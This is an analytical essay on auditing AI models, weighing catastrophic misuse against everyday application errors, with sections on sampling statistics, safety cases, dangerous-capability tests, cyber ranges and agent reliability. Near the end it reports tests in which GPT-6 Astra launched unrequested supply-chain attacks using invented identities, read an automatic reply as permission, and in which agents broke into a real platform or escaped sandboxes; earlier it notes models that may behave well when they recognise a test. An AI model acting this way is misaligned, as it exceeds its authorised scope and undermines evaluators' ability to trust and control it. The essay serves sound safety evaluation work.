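But a risk depends on its probability as well as its size. Shevlane and colleagues themselves note that even well-resourced terrorist groups often fail to cause large-scale harm. In *AI safety is not a model property*, Narayanan and Kapoor point out that instructions for making pathogens are already on the internet. The hard steps that follow are obtaining materials, growing a culture without killing it or infecting oneself, and spreading the agent. They accept that AI could help somewhat with those steps too. Irreversible harm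 is also not limited to catastrophes, since a wrong decision about a benefit or a visa can permanently ruin one person's life.

Another argument is that a developer may not pay for all the damage its model contributes to. Most victims of an epidemic would never have bought or used the model, so their losses are not reflected in its price. A company also cannot lose more than it owns. If a developer worth $2 billion contributes to $10 billion of damage, it can pay for at most a fifth of that. Kierans and colleagues compare this with nuclear power, where an accident could cost more than the whole industry can pay. The US Price-Anderson Act of 1957 caps the industry's liability at the most insurance it can get. Victims receive money quickly, but the cap does not limit the damage.

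The law can make developers pay for part of the damage. Nuclear operators are liable for harm that third parties cause if the operator's security was inadequate, and Kierans and colleagues would apply the same principle to AI developers whose models others misuse. They also warn that competition pushes companies to favour capabilities over thorough safety work. Developers therefore have some reason to prevent a catastrophe, but less than the full damage would justify. This argument for ranking catastrophic misuse above application-level errors is weaker than it looks, because many of those errors also harm people who are not customers.

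Releasing a model can be irreversible. A developer that runs a model on its own computers can close an account, tighten a filter or withdraw the model. If it publishes the weights, the numbers that store what the model has learned, anyone can copy them and train away the refusals, and nobody can recall the copies. Shevlane and colleagues recommend widening access step by step as evidence of safety accumulates, which a developer can no longer do once it has published the weights.

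Narayanan and Kapoor reply that the relevant measure is marginal risk, the danger a release adds to that of the models and other tools people already have. A new open model adds almost no risk if it is no better than one thousands of people have already downloaded. In 2024 they reported that a larger study they had joined found little added risk from open models in automated searches for software flaws, but substantial added risk in sexual images made without consent. The first result depends on what models could do at the time, so an auditor would have to repeat the comparison for each new generation. For models that stay on the developer's computers, the argument about irreversible release applies only if someone steals the weights.

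### The case for putting application-level errors first

Raji, Kumar and colleagues (2022) observe in *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* that many AI products on the market do not work. They selected 283 cases from a repository of more than 800 incidents compiled by journalists and others. In each case, which dated from 2012 to 2021, a failure of the technology had led to the reported harm. They sorted the failures into four groups.

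| Kind of failure | Example |
|---|---|
| Impossible task | Software that claims to recognise criminals by their faces |
| Engineering failure | Idaho's formula for disability support, whose builders discarded two-thirds of their records because of errors |
| Failure after deployment | A search engine that answered a question about seizures with a list of things not to do |
| Failure of communication | Facial recognition that a vendor marketed to police with too low a confidence threshold |

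Application-level errors have already caused harm, sometimes on a large scale. Michigan's MiDAS system falsely accused more than 20,000 people of unemployment fraud, and one of them had to file for bankruptcy. News reports can establish that such failures are real and varied, but not what share of systems fail, because systems that work are rarely reported on. To show that a particular product often makes errors, an auditor needs a sample of its use.

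Most of the people in these cases could not have avoided the system by taking their business elsewhere. One of the clearest examples is the British investigation of cheating in English-language tests, for which the testing company used voice recognition to find people who had sat the test for someone else. The company marked 58 per cent of 58,459 tests as invalid and another 39 per cent as questionable, and the Home Office began cancelling visas. Experts' estimates of the error rate ranged from 1 to 30 per cent. If those rates apply to the roughly 34,000 tests marked invalid, between about 340 and 10,000 of the findings were false. About 12,500 people appealed against their immigration decisions and 3,600 won, though only a fraction of them won by disproving the accusation.

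The same case shows that a deployer may know little about the system it relies on. The Home Office lacked the expertise to check the results and did not ask an expert at that stage. In another case, the American Civil Liberties Union ran Amazon's facial recognition at its default setting, and it matched 28 members of Congress with police mugshots. Amazon answered that police should use a confidence threshold of 95 or 99 per cent, but it had promoted the service with thresholds of 80 or 85 per cent. At least one police force said it had not known it needed to change the default.

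However, a deployer can count a model's mistakes without seeing inside it. The bank can put its own customers' questions to the assistant, and the Home Office could have asked people to listen to a random sample of the recordings. The deployer can't find out this way why an error occurs, or whether it will return when the developer changes the model. It also can't rely on the developer's tests alone. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024), which reproduces Raji and colleagues' taxonomy, warns that some faults appear only in realistic use, so even an informative evaluation of the model cannot establish how the product will work.

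Narayanan and Kapoor support the downstream side less directly. *AI safety is not a model property* is mainly about misuse, and it argues that one has to specify a context before asking whether a model is safe. For example, a propagandist could have a model that refuses to write anything false summarise true news stories, then add the misleading context himself. If that is right, an auditor who examines only the model can never certify that it is safe from misuse. But this would not show that application-level errors such as wrong fees matter more than catastrophes such as epidemics. Narayanan and Kapoor even make an exception for people who rely on false legal or medical advice, a case in which they think it makes sense to study the model itself.

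The two sides disagree more about how well existing tests work than about values. Shevlane and colleagues, citing earlier work by Raji, left incompetent performance out of their proposal because they thought existing tests of accuracy and robustness would cover it. They did not call such failures unimportant. Their approach works only if someone runs those tests well, and Raji and colleagues give reasons to doubt that. One review they cite found 81 non-randomised studies comparing diagnostic software with doctors. The median study used four experts, and the overall risk of bias was high. Hundreds of hospitals adopted a sepsis prediction model that outside researchers later found to be poorly calibrated for other hospitals.

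On the other side, *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) criticizes most evaluation suites for measuring general capabilities instead of specific risks, and asks developers to establish which dangerous capabilities a model has and how controllable it is. Korzekwa (2023), in *Product safety is a poor model for AI governance*, objects that many proposed AI policies fail to confront the technical and strategic realities of creating powerful AI safely. An auditor could accept all of these complaints, because good tests for ordinary failures exist but companies often run them badly, while very few tests for catastrophic misuse existed in 2023 and work on them had only begun.

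### Whether firms would fix ordinary errors anyway

An economist might accept everything in Raji and colleagues' catalogue and still argue that outside auditors, who are scarce, should look for catastrophic misuse because commercial pressure to prevent it is weakest. If a bank's AI assistant misstates fees, customers complain and some leave. The bank then has a reason to fix the problem, and its contract may allow it to press its supplier to help. Nobody pays a developer for preventing an epidemic. Raji and colleagues concede part of this argument when they describe functionality as a safety risk that is aligned with profit.

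This is the best argument for putting catastrophic misuse first, because it holds even if ordinary errors cause more harm in total. But it assumes that deployers face commercial pressure to fix errors, and in many of the worst cases they don't. People who claim benefits from a public agency can't switch to a competitor. Some errors also save the deployer money or serve its policy. Indiana's automated welfare system increased denials of applications by 54 per cent, and the governor kept it going. Small losses create little pressure, because a customer who loses $5 may never notice and won't hire a lawyer if she does.

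The law only partly fills these gaps. In 2022, Raji and colleagues found that defective software had never led to a products-liability verdict in the United States. Courts had doubted whether software was a product and had left purely financial losses to contract law. Warranties mainly protect the buyer, and only up to roughly the purchase price. The Federal Trade Commission can act against misleading claims about a product, which would cover much of the fourth group in the table, but it has to learn of the problem first.

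Commercial pressure therefore justifies leaving the checking of a bank's fee assistant largely to the bank. The same argument doesn't apply to a system that decides who receives unemployment benefit, because the people affected can't leave it and many can't tell when it is wrong.

### An invented comparison of expected losses

Expected loss, the size of a harm multiplied by its probability, puts both risks on one scale. In a hypothetical example, an application handles 10 million requests a year and gets 1 per cent of them wrong. Each of these 100,000 errors costs someone $5, for a total loss of $500,000 a year. The underlying model also has a 1-in-10,000 chance each year of enabling a catastrophe that costs $10 billion. The expected loss from the catastrophe is $1 million a year, twice the loss from the errors, so the auditor should apparently start with the catastrophe.

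| Yearly chance of the catastrophe | Expected loss from the catastrophe | Expected loss from errors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | $1,000,000 | $500,000 |
| 1 in 20,000 | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | $10,000 | $500,000 |

If the true chance of the catastrophe is half the assumed chance, its expected harm equals that of the errors. If the true chance is 100 times smaller than assumed, the errors do 50 times as much expected harm as the catastrophe.

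The bank could measure the 1 per cent in an afternoon, but nobody knows the probability of an AI catastrophe to within a factor of 100. There are no past AI catastrophes to count, so an analyst has to multiply guesses, such as how many people would try, how many of them would get help from the model that they could not get elsewhere, and how many would then complete the remaining steps. If each of the three guesses could be five times too high or too low, the product could be wrong by a factor of 125 in either direction.

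The ranking of the two risks also depends on what the analyst counts. Three such applications on the same model would lose a total of $1.5 million a year, while the catastrophe would still count once. But a society might reasonably pay more to avoid losing $10 billion at once than to avoid losing the same amount in $5 errors, because it can recover from the errors as they occur. The expected-loss calculation is useful for showing that the decision depends on the probability of catastrophe, but that probability has to be estimated some other way.

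### What sampling can prove

Sampling could supply such a number for application-level errors. By the 3/*n* rule used earlier for the bank's assistant, if 3,000 independent tests produce no failures, the failure rate is at most 0.1 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence. The rule comes from setting (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>, the chance of *n* clean runs at failure rate *p*, equal to 0.05. Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*.

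Surgeons use the same rule for complications they have not yet seen. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, which takes the rule from a 1983 paper by the statistician Hanley, advises surgeons to look at the upper limit of the risk rather than assume a technique is safe because nothing has gone wrong.

The rule suits frequent errors well. If the assistant gets 1 per cent of its answers wrong, the chance that 300 random questions all produce correct answers is just under 5 per cent, so a few hundred questions will usually expose the problem. This holds only if the questions are a random sample of what customers ask, the marking is right, and the system stays the same, so the count restarts from zero whenever the developer updates the model.

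For rare failures, the required number of tests is impractically large. In the invented example, a 1-in-10,000 yearly chance of failure spread over 10 million requests is 1 in 100 billion per request. An auditor would need to sample 300 billion requests without a failure to bound the risk at that level, which is 30,000 years of the application's traffic.

Decades ago, aircraft engineers faced the problem of testing for very rare failures. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, by Butler and Finelli, considers a system that should have a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. Observing a single failure would take about 1.1 million years when testing one copy, and 114 years when testing 10,000 copies.

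Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, reached the same conclusion using Bayesian reasoning, in which an observer revises an initial belief as evidence comes in. An observer with no prior opinion who sees a program run for 1,000 hours without failure should give even odds that it will run for another 1,000 without failure. To give even odds on a million hours after the same test, the observer must already have believed before the test that the program would run that long.

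Finding and fixing failures improves reliability less and less as testing continues. In test data from a military-style command system, Littlewood and Strigini show that the expected time to the next failure was about 289 units after 40 failures and 1,054 after 130. By then, the testers had run the program for nearly 12 times as long, but it was less than four times as reliable. The common faults appear first and engineers remove them, which leaves the rare ones. A fix can also introduce a new fault.

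Computers have since made mass testing much easier. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, accept that this removes some of the old obstacle, but doubts then remain about the test set-up. An auditor could now send a model millions of questions, but if the marking program cannot recognise a certain kind of dangerous answer, it will pass every answer of that kind.

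More tests would not solve the problem of adversaries. The 3/*n* bound applies to the average failure rate over inputs like those sampled, but an attacker needs only one input that fails. A phrase that unlocks dangerous help might turn up once in a trillion random conversations and still be easy to find for someone who searches. The problem is more general in software engineering. Littlewood and Strigini stress that a program's reliability is specific to its environment, and that nobody has a method for converting its failure rate in one environment into its failure rate in another. A failure rate measured with bank customers therefore cannot be converted into a failure rate under attack.

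It would also be a mistake to put the upper bounds themselves into the expected-loss table. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that such bounds become too pessimistic when combined and can give incoherent results when used to compare risks. One risk would look larger than another simply because the auditor had tested it less.

### What can take the place of sampling

One substitute is to show that the model lacks the capability. If it cannot guide someone through a necessary step in making a pathogen, then no jailbreak will extract that guidance, however many people try. The auditor also does not have to estimate a tiny probability, because a real capability should appear fairly often when skilled testers switch off the safeguards, give the model good tools and coach it. A moderate number of attempts is therefore informative. The evidence is strongest when the test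 is easier than the real task, because a model that fails the test will probably fail the task too.

Shevlane and colleagues list several ways an audit can miss a dangerous capability. Testers may not know how to bring it out. GPT-3 had existed for many months before researchers showed that it solved problems much better when prompted to reason step by step. Tools that appear after the audit may supply what the model lacked. A model that recognises a test might also behave well on purpose, which is one reason they advise against relying on behaviour alone. Once a model can do the dangerous task, the auditor can no longer rely on its incapability and has to judge the safeguards instead.

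The other substitute is a structured safety argument, often called a safety case, which Kierans and colleagues trace to nuclear energy and other safety-critical industries. The developer claims, for instance, that releasing the model will not materially raise the chance of an engineered epidemic, and divides this into smaller claims that together would establish it. The smaller claims might be that the safeguards block nearly all dangerous requests, that monitoring catches people who keep trying, and that no one can steal the model's weights. The developer then gives evidence for each, and a reviewer can challenge the weakest claim.

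Such an argument can look stronger than it is, especially when it relies on layers of defence. Suppose a model fails to refuse one dangerous request in 1,000, and a separate filter also misses one in 1,000. If the two failed independently, only one request in a million would pass both. But a request that is hard for one to recognise is likely to be hard for the other. If the filter misses half of the requests that the model fails to refuse, one in 2,000 gets through, 500 times as many. Littlewood and Strigini describe this effect in aircraft and other systems that run several separately written versions of a program. The versions fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent, partly because some inputs are harder for all the programmers to handle correctly.

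A developer's record of releasing models without a catastrophe is weak evidence that its next model will be safe. Under Laplace's rule of succession, an observer who starts with no opinion and sees *n* successes in *n* trials should put the chance of another success at (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). After ten models without a catastrophe, that is 11/12, which leaves about an 8 per cent chance that the eleventh will cause one. The rule also assumes that the trials are similar, but a more capable model differs from earlier ones in its capacity to cause a catastrophe.

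Littlewood and Strigini found that combining different kinds of evidence helps, but not by the several orders of magnitude needed to meet the strictest requirements. Their later article recommends stating both a claim and the degree of confidence in it. An auditor of an AI model might report, for example, being 80 per cent confident that the model gives no useful help with pathogens. The evidence could support that statement, though it is much less reassuring than "one in a million".

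### When an audit is worth its cost

An audit prevents harm only if it changes what somebody does, so it is worth paying for only if at least one possible result would change a decision, such as whether to release the model, add a safeguard or narrow the product.

Suppose an audit of the bank's assistant costs $50,000 and has a 30 per cent chance of finding a fault that causes half of the $500,000 yearly loss. Fixing the fault would cost $20,000 and save $250,000, a net saving of $230,000. The audit is then worth 0.3 × $230,000, or $69,000, which is $19,000 more than it costs. If the bank's managers have already decided to launch the assistant unchanged, the audit is worth nothing.

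The same reasoning applies to the catastrophe. Suppose that 99 models in 100 are harmless and the other has a 1 per cent yearly chance of causing the $10 billion loss, so that the average chance is still the 1 in 10,000 used before. If an audit always identified the dangerous model and the developer then held it back, the audit would save $1 million a year on average. But if the audit also wrongly flagged one harmless model in 20, and each delay cost $20 million, the false alarms would cost about as much as the audit saved. Uncertainty about whether a model is dangerous is therefore a reason to audit it only if the audit can distinguish dangerous models from harmless ones.

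Narayanan and Kapoor's advice on red-teaming fits this standard. They think it is pointless to ask whether a model can be misused, because the answer is always yes, and an answer known in advance cannot change a decision. They want red teams, preferably from outside the company, to find out what new things the best models let attackers do, so that people who run email filters or social networks can prepare. On this view, the audit may be worthwhile even if the developer releases the model anyway, because it changes defenders' decisions.

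Developers can also leave themselves free to change their plans after an audit. Shevlane and colleagues want worrying results to delay or pause training. They also advise developers not to promise customers or investors firm release dates, because such promises make it hard to act on a bad result. Deployers can ignore results too. New York's public transport authority went ahead with a facial recognition programme after a trial that, according to Raji and colleagues, had a reported error rate of 100 per cent.

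## Tests of the model alone: dangerous capability and reliability

A developer can decide before a test what it will do if the result is bad. Anthropic did this in 2023, when it pledged not to release certain models until it had safety measures that could contain them. The pledge had its first real test in May 2025, with the release of Claude Opus 4. TIME's *New Claude Model Prompts Safeguards at Anthropic* reports that the model did better than earlier ones in internal tests of advising novices on biological weapons, so the company released it with tighter computer security and stronger defences against jailbreaks. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, was not certain that the model was dangerous but could not rule it out.

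Anthropic had tested the model on its own, outside any customer's product. Researchers often test reliability the same way, so auditors of catastrophic misuse and auditors of application-level errors can share many methods. However, they draw different and sometimes opposite conclusions from the results.

### How a dangerous-capability test is built

Testers begin with a threat scenario, a description of who might cause harm with the model and how. In the scenario behind Anthropic's decision, someone with a basic science education tries to make a biological weapon. Nobody can run that experiment, so testers choose proxy tasks, safer exercises that need some of the same skills. The model may have to answer questions about laboratory work in a biology test, or break into a simulated network in a cyberattack test. A proxy always leaves something out, such as the materials and practical skill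 that a real attacker would need.

Next, testers remove the safeguards. Before OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November 2026, the biosecurity group SecureBio tested several versions of it. One ran without the classifiers that screen for biological misuse, another had neither classifiers nor trained refusals, and others had the full safeguards that customers get. According to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), the group received access on 26 October and delivered its final report on 13 November, less than three weeks later.

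Refusals can hide a lot of what a model knows. OpenAI's biology model, GPT-Rosalind-6, has the same weights as its main model, GPT-6 Astra, but refuses fewer requests and is available only to approved organisations. According to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó una IA para biología que responde más consultas de riesgo* (2026), Astra refused 29.2 per cent of the questions on a test of hazardous biological knowledge and got 63.3 per cent right, while Rosalind refused 9.4 per cent and got 78.3 per cent right.

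OpenAI treats 80 per cent on this test as indicating "High" capability, so Rosalind fell just short. But OpenAI also calculates a score that counts every refusal as correct, and on that score Rosalind reached 85.0 per cent. This is cautious, since the model would presumably have got some of the refused questions wrong. With the adjustment, Rosalind passed the High threshold on three of four biology tests, and OpenAI classed it as High. Smaller details of the set-up also affect scores. On the same day, OpenAI lowered Astra's result on another biology test from 61.6 to 59.2 per cent, because Astra had been able to search the web during the test and the comparison models had not.

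Finally, the developer compares the results with a threshold that triggers protection. In OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the level above High is Critical. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) explains that a model is Critical for cybersecurity if it can independently find unknown vulnerabilities in secure systems, or plan and carry out sophisticated attacks on well-protected targets with little or no human guidance. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra, which was still in development, had reached this level. It paused all work on Astra except work that met stricter rules on isolated testing, network access and protection of the model's weights.

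By the time it released Astra in September, OpenAI had concluded that the model could, with the right tools and access, attack many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. The Indian Express' *OpenAI's new Astra model can code better* reports that Astra, tested without its production safeguards, scored 100 per cent on a benchmark for turning known software flaws into working attacks, compared with 78.5 per cent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra also found and used two previously unknown flaws.

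OpenAI raised the ratings further with its next release. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) lists separate sets of tests for High and Critical biological capability. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026), OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra and its sister model Sol Critical for cybersecurity and High for biology and chemistry. It also rated Astra High for AI self-improvement, which covers AI systems speeding up AI research.

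In the same month, Anthropic reached the more reassuring conclusion that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed CB-2, the company's second threshold for biological risk. In one exercise, expert teams used the model to write research reports, and graders gave no report more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The blogger thezvi, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agrees with the decision but asks what score would have crossed the threshold. An outside auditor would need to know this too, because she cannot check a company's conclusion against an unstated threshold. OpenAI's 80 per cent threshold is easier to check, though a model that scores just above it is hardly more useful to a terrorist than one that scores just below.

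### Simulated network attacks

Cyberattacks are easier to simulate than epidemics, so a proxy can be much more realistic. Many tests are capture-the-flag challenges, puzzles in which the solver exploits a weakness to find a hidden string of characters. Ghanem (2025), who worked on this problem at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), explains in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* that these challenges are too simple and unrealistic for advanced AI and rarely include the monitoring that an attacker would face. AISI therefore builds cyber ranges, simulated networks that an attacker has to take over in many steps.

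One of these ranges, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a corporate network. AISI gives each agent up to 100 million tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, from May 2026, reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed the attack in 6 of 10 attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. Mythos Preview also completed another range, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10 attempts. No model had done so before, including an earlier version of Mythos Preview, so a new version of a model needs a new test even if its name stays the same.

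The test was easier than most real attacks because the agents started with access to the network, which AISI had built without active defenders or any penalty for setting off alarms. AISI concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company systems once it had access to them.

Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI then spent five months on a harder range, Zero Energy, and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it. The network has endpoint protection and three separately administered sections, and its builders did not plant a route for the attacker to find. GPT-6.2 Astra nevertheless took over its target in all 12 runs. GPT-6 Astra did so in all 11 runs it finished, according to Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, while GPT-5.6 Sol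 failed every time. The median successful run cost $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

This doesn't prove that the models could break into any company. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists the main reasons. AISI had disabled the models' safeguards, the network had no security team, and some Windows protections were off for technical reasons. A mistake in the router's settings also let the models reach internal services that they should have had to break into first. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned that the test provides no evidence that a model could evade a capable security team.

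AISI regards its results as a minimum, because better tools, bigger budgets or human guidance could improve them. That is right for the simulated network, but a real network may be harder or easier to attack than Zero Energy. Haigh thinks many are easier.

### How testers measure reliability

The hypothetical bank from the earlier sections cares less about what the model can do at its best than about what it does for every customer. Most benchmarks don't measure this. They give each task to a model once and report the share that it completes. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, borrowed four questions from aviation, nuclear power and other safety-critical fields:

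- Does the agent get the same result when it repeats a task? (consistency)
- Does it still succeed when the wording or the technical environment changes? (robustness)
- Does it know when it is likely to fail? (predictability)
- How much damage do its failures do? (safety)

They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. One of their two benchmarks, GAIA, has 165 tasks for a general assistant, such as finding information on the web and working with files. The other, τ-bench, is close to what the bank needs. In it, an agent talks to a simulated airline customer and can change bookings or pay refunds.

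Rabanser and colleagues ran each task five times under identical conditions. They also had the agents attempt five rewordings of each task, made software tools fail with a probability of 20 per cent, and changed details such as date formats. After each task, they asked the agent how confident it was that it had succeeded.

For consistency, they took the share *p* of successful runs on each task and averaged (2*p* − 1)<sup>2</sup> over all tasks. A task scores 1 if the agent always completes it or always fails it, and 0 if the agent completes it half the time. An agent that fails every run therefore gets the highest consistency score, so an auditor has to look at accuracy as well.

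To measure robustness to wording, they divided accuracy on the reworded tasks by accuracy on the originals and capped the result at 1. This score can fail to reflect a problem that the bank would care about. Suppose an agent gets 60 of 100 questions right in their original wording. When the questions are reworded, it gets 20 of those 60 wrong but 20 others right. The score is still 1, although 20 customers lost a correct answer because of how they phrased their question.

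Predictability has two parts, calibration and discrimination. An agent is well calibrated if it succeeds on about 80 per cent of the tasks for which it states 80 per cent confidence. It discriminates well if it gives higher confidence to the answers that turn out to be right. An assistant that is right four times out of five and always states 80 per cent confidence would be perfectly calibrated, but its confidence would not help anyone decide which answers to check. The bank needs discrimination if it wants to pass doubtful cases to a clerk.

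Over 24 months of releases, accuracy rose much faster than reliability. Overall reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. Agents that could complete a task still failed it on some repeated runs. Most handled broken tools well but were more sensitive to rewording. Calibration improved noticeably, but discrimination improved only on τ-bench, and it worsened on GAIA for some of the newest models. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models know more ways to attempt the same task.

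The safety results are the most relevant for a bank. Recent models broke the rules of τ-bench less often than older ones, and serious violations were rare. The most common violation in all models was a wrong charge or refund. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall score because an agent that causes a disaster 1 per cent of the time and otherwise behaves well would get a good average.

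The study covers only two benchmarks, with one set of agent software for each, and relies on another AI model to judge safety. An earlier study found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench, so Rabanser and colleagues used only the other 26. Agents looked more accurate and better calibrated on those 26 tasks than on all 50. An auditor who used the full set would have counted mistakes in the answer key as agent errors.

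### Counting false answers

To measure false answers, a tester needs questions with known answers and a rule for scoring "I don't know". Suppose one assistant answers all of 100 questions and gets 80 right, while another answers 70, gets 66 right and responds "I don't know" to the other 30. The first is more accurate, by 80 per cent to 66, but it gives 20 false answers and the second gives 4, so a bank would probably prefer the second.

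OpenAI takes the opposite approach to refusals in biology. When it counts a refusal as a correct answer, it assumes that the model has the knowledge and is withholding it. But when a customer asks about overdraft fees, a refusal leaves the question unanswered. Two auditors could therefore run the same questions on the same model and reasonably score the same refusal differently.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes some reliability tests alongside its tests for dangerous capabilities, with sections on health questions, simulated users in mental distress, and false statements in cases that users had flagged. Flagged cases help a developer find weaknesses, but they don't give an error rate for ordinary use, because people flag only the errors they notice. The health scores show why someone else should repeat a developer's tests. On 22 September, 19 days after the card came out,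 OpenAI (2026) corrected Astra's results on HealthBench, a benchmark of medical conversations, because it had misconfigured the original evaluation.

### One success rate, two meanings

GPT-5.5 completed the 32-step attack in 3 of 10 attempts. Suppose its true success rate is 30 per cent and the attempts are independent. An attacker who can try five times needs only one success. The chance that all five attempts fail is 0.7<sup>5</sup>, or about 17 per cent, so the attacker has about an 83 per cent chance of succeeding. If a security company sells the same skill as a service, and five customers in a row need a successful test of their networks, the chance of five successes is 0.3<sup>5</sup>, or about 0.2 per cent.

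Researchers call these two measures pass@k and pass^k. Pass@k is the probability of at least one success in *k* attempts, 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*k*</sup>, where *p* is the success rate of a single attempt. Pass^k is the probability that all *k* attempts succeed, *p*<sup>*k*</sup>.

| Success rate of one attempt | At least one success in five (pass@5) | Five successes in five (pass^5) |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 23% | under 0.001% |
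| 30% | 83% | 0.2% |
| 60% | 99% | 8% |
| 90% | over 99.9% | 59% |
| 99% | over 99.9% | 95% |

A model that succeeds 30 per cent of the time is therefore already a serious concern for an auditor of catastrophic misuse, though an auditor of applications would reject it as useless. If its success rate improves to 90 per cent, an attacker's chance of succeeding at least once in five attempts rises only from 83 per cent to almost 100, but a deployer's chance of succeeding all five times rises from almost nothing to 59 per cent. Most of the danger comes early in a model's progress, before the model is dependable enough to be useful.

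Ten attempts are too few to estimate pass@5 or pass^5 precisely. If a model succeeds in 3 of 10, its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 7 to 65 per cent (the 95 per cent confidence interval). That puts pass@5 between 29 and 99 per cent and pass^5 between almost zero and 12 per cent. The uncertainty hardly affects the deployer's decision, because even a pass^5 of 12 per cent is unacceptable, but it matters a great deal for misuse. GPT-6.2 Astra solved Zero Energy in all 12 of its runs, so it clearly can solve it. But by the 3/*n* rule, those runs show only that its failure rate is below about one in four, and a rate near that limit would be far too high for a product.

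The formula for pass@k also assumes that failed attempts have little consequence for the attacker and that he can recognise a success. Both are plausible for someone who attacks thousands of poorly monitored networks, since he will know when he controls one. In a well-monitored network, a failed attempt may alert the defenders. In biology, someone who gets five different sets of instructions from a model may have no way to tell which is right without trying each in a laboratory, so retries help him less than they help a hacker.

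Averages over several tasks can also mislead. Suppose two agents each complete 30 per cent of their runs on a set of ten tasks. The first has a 30 per cent chance on each task, so retries help the attacker as the table shows. The second always completes three of the tasks and never completes the other seven, so both measures stay at 30 per cent however many attempts it makes. A deployer could safely give it those three tasks. Rabanser and colleagues' consistency score is 0.16 for the first agent and 1 for the second.

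### Task lengths at 50 and 80 per cent

Testers also describe a model's ability by its time horizon, the length of the tasks that it completes with a given probability. They measure length by the time a human expert needs. The research non-profit METR estimates time horizons for software tasks at success rates of 50 and 80 per cent, and AISI does the same for cyber tasks. For example, AISI estimates that Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80 per cent of the time at cyber tasks that take an expert 16 minutes, if the tasks resemble those in AISI's test set.

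A model's 50 per cent horizon is always longer than its 80 per cent horizon, because models fail more often at longer tasks. The 50 per cent horizon is more informative about misuse, because an attacker can try again after a failure. The 80 per cent horizon is closer to what a deployer needs, but it still overstates the length of task a deployer can rely on, because an agent that succeeds 80 per cent of the time completes five tasks in a row only about a third of the time.

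We can also express the difference as a delay. Suppose a model has a horizon of 10 hours at 50 per cent and 2 hours at 80 per cent. The first is five times the second, or about 2.3 doublings. AISI calculates from METR's data that the 80 per cent horizon for software has doubled every 4.2 months since late 2024. If both horizons double at that rate, models will reach 10 hours at 80 per cent about ten months later. In this example, an attacker could use models for day-long tasks about ten months before a careful company would trust them with the same work.

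In February 2026, AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks that models can complete with an 80 per cent success rate was doubling every 4.7 months. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did much better than this trend predicted. Mythos Preview completed all six of the longest tasks, which take experts 8 to 12 hours, on every attempt, even though AISI had capped each attempt at 2.5 million tokens to keep results comparable with those of older models. Because AISI has no tasks longer than these, it can't tell where such a model's success rate starts to fall. An auditor of misuse doesn't need a more precise measurement to see cause for concern, but a deployer learns little from these results about whether the model can handle a week of work.

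### Attacks that nobody requested

In the tests described so far, the model was told to attack, but AISI also tested whether GPT-6 Astra would attack targets outside its instructions. The model worked on a simulated security exercise, with the classifiers that normally block such activity switched off. According to Punto Informatico's *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain*, AISI first gave it a summary of earlier failed attempts. In some runs, the model then proposed a supply-chain attack, in which an attacker plants malicious code in software that the target relies on. It wrote the code, invented several identities, built trust with harmless contributions and used its other identities to post comments supporting its work. The simulated reviewer accepted the code.

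Astra completed such an attack in 29.2 per cent of runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol and none for GPT-5.5, as Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports. AISI then rewrote the instructions to state that only the listed local systems were in scope, but Astra still occasionally completed attacks on simulated internet targets.

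Astra often asked for permission first and received an automatic reply that told it to use its best judgement. It sometimes took this as approval, even when it had noted in its written reasoning that the reply was probably automatic. A deployer can act on this finding by making sure that no automatic message in its system could be mistaken for approval.

OpenAI's own test ranked the models in the opposite order. After its agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, the company built an evaluation that gives a model a difficult or impossible task and checks whether it goes beyond the permitted targets. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48 per cent of cases and GPT-6 Astra in none, again without production safeguards. Other tests by OpenAI and Anthropic also show newer models staying within bounds more often. In OpenAI's honeypot test, which tempts the model with a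 forbidden shortcut, GPT-6 Cyber stayed within bounds 99.93 per cent of the time, according to Business Today's *An AI model that can hack?*. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) gives the results of an Anthropic test that ran more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an enclosed test environment, and counted how often a model used passwords or files from outside it.

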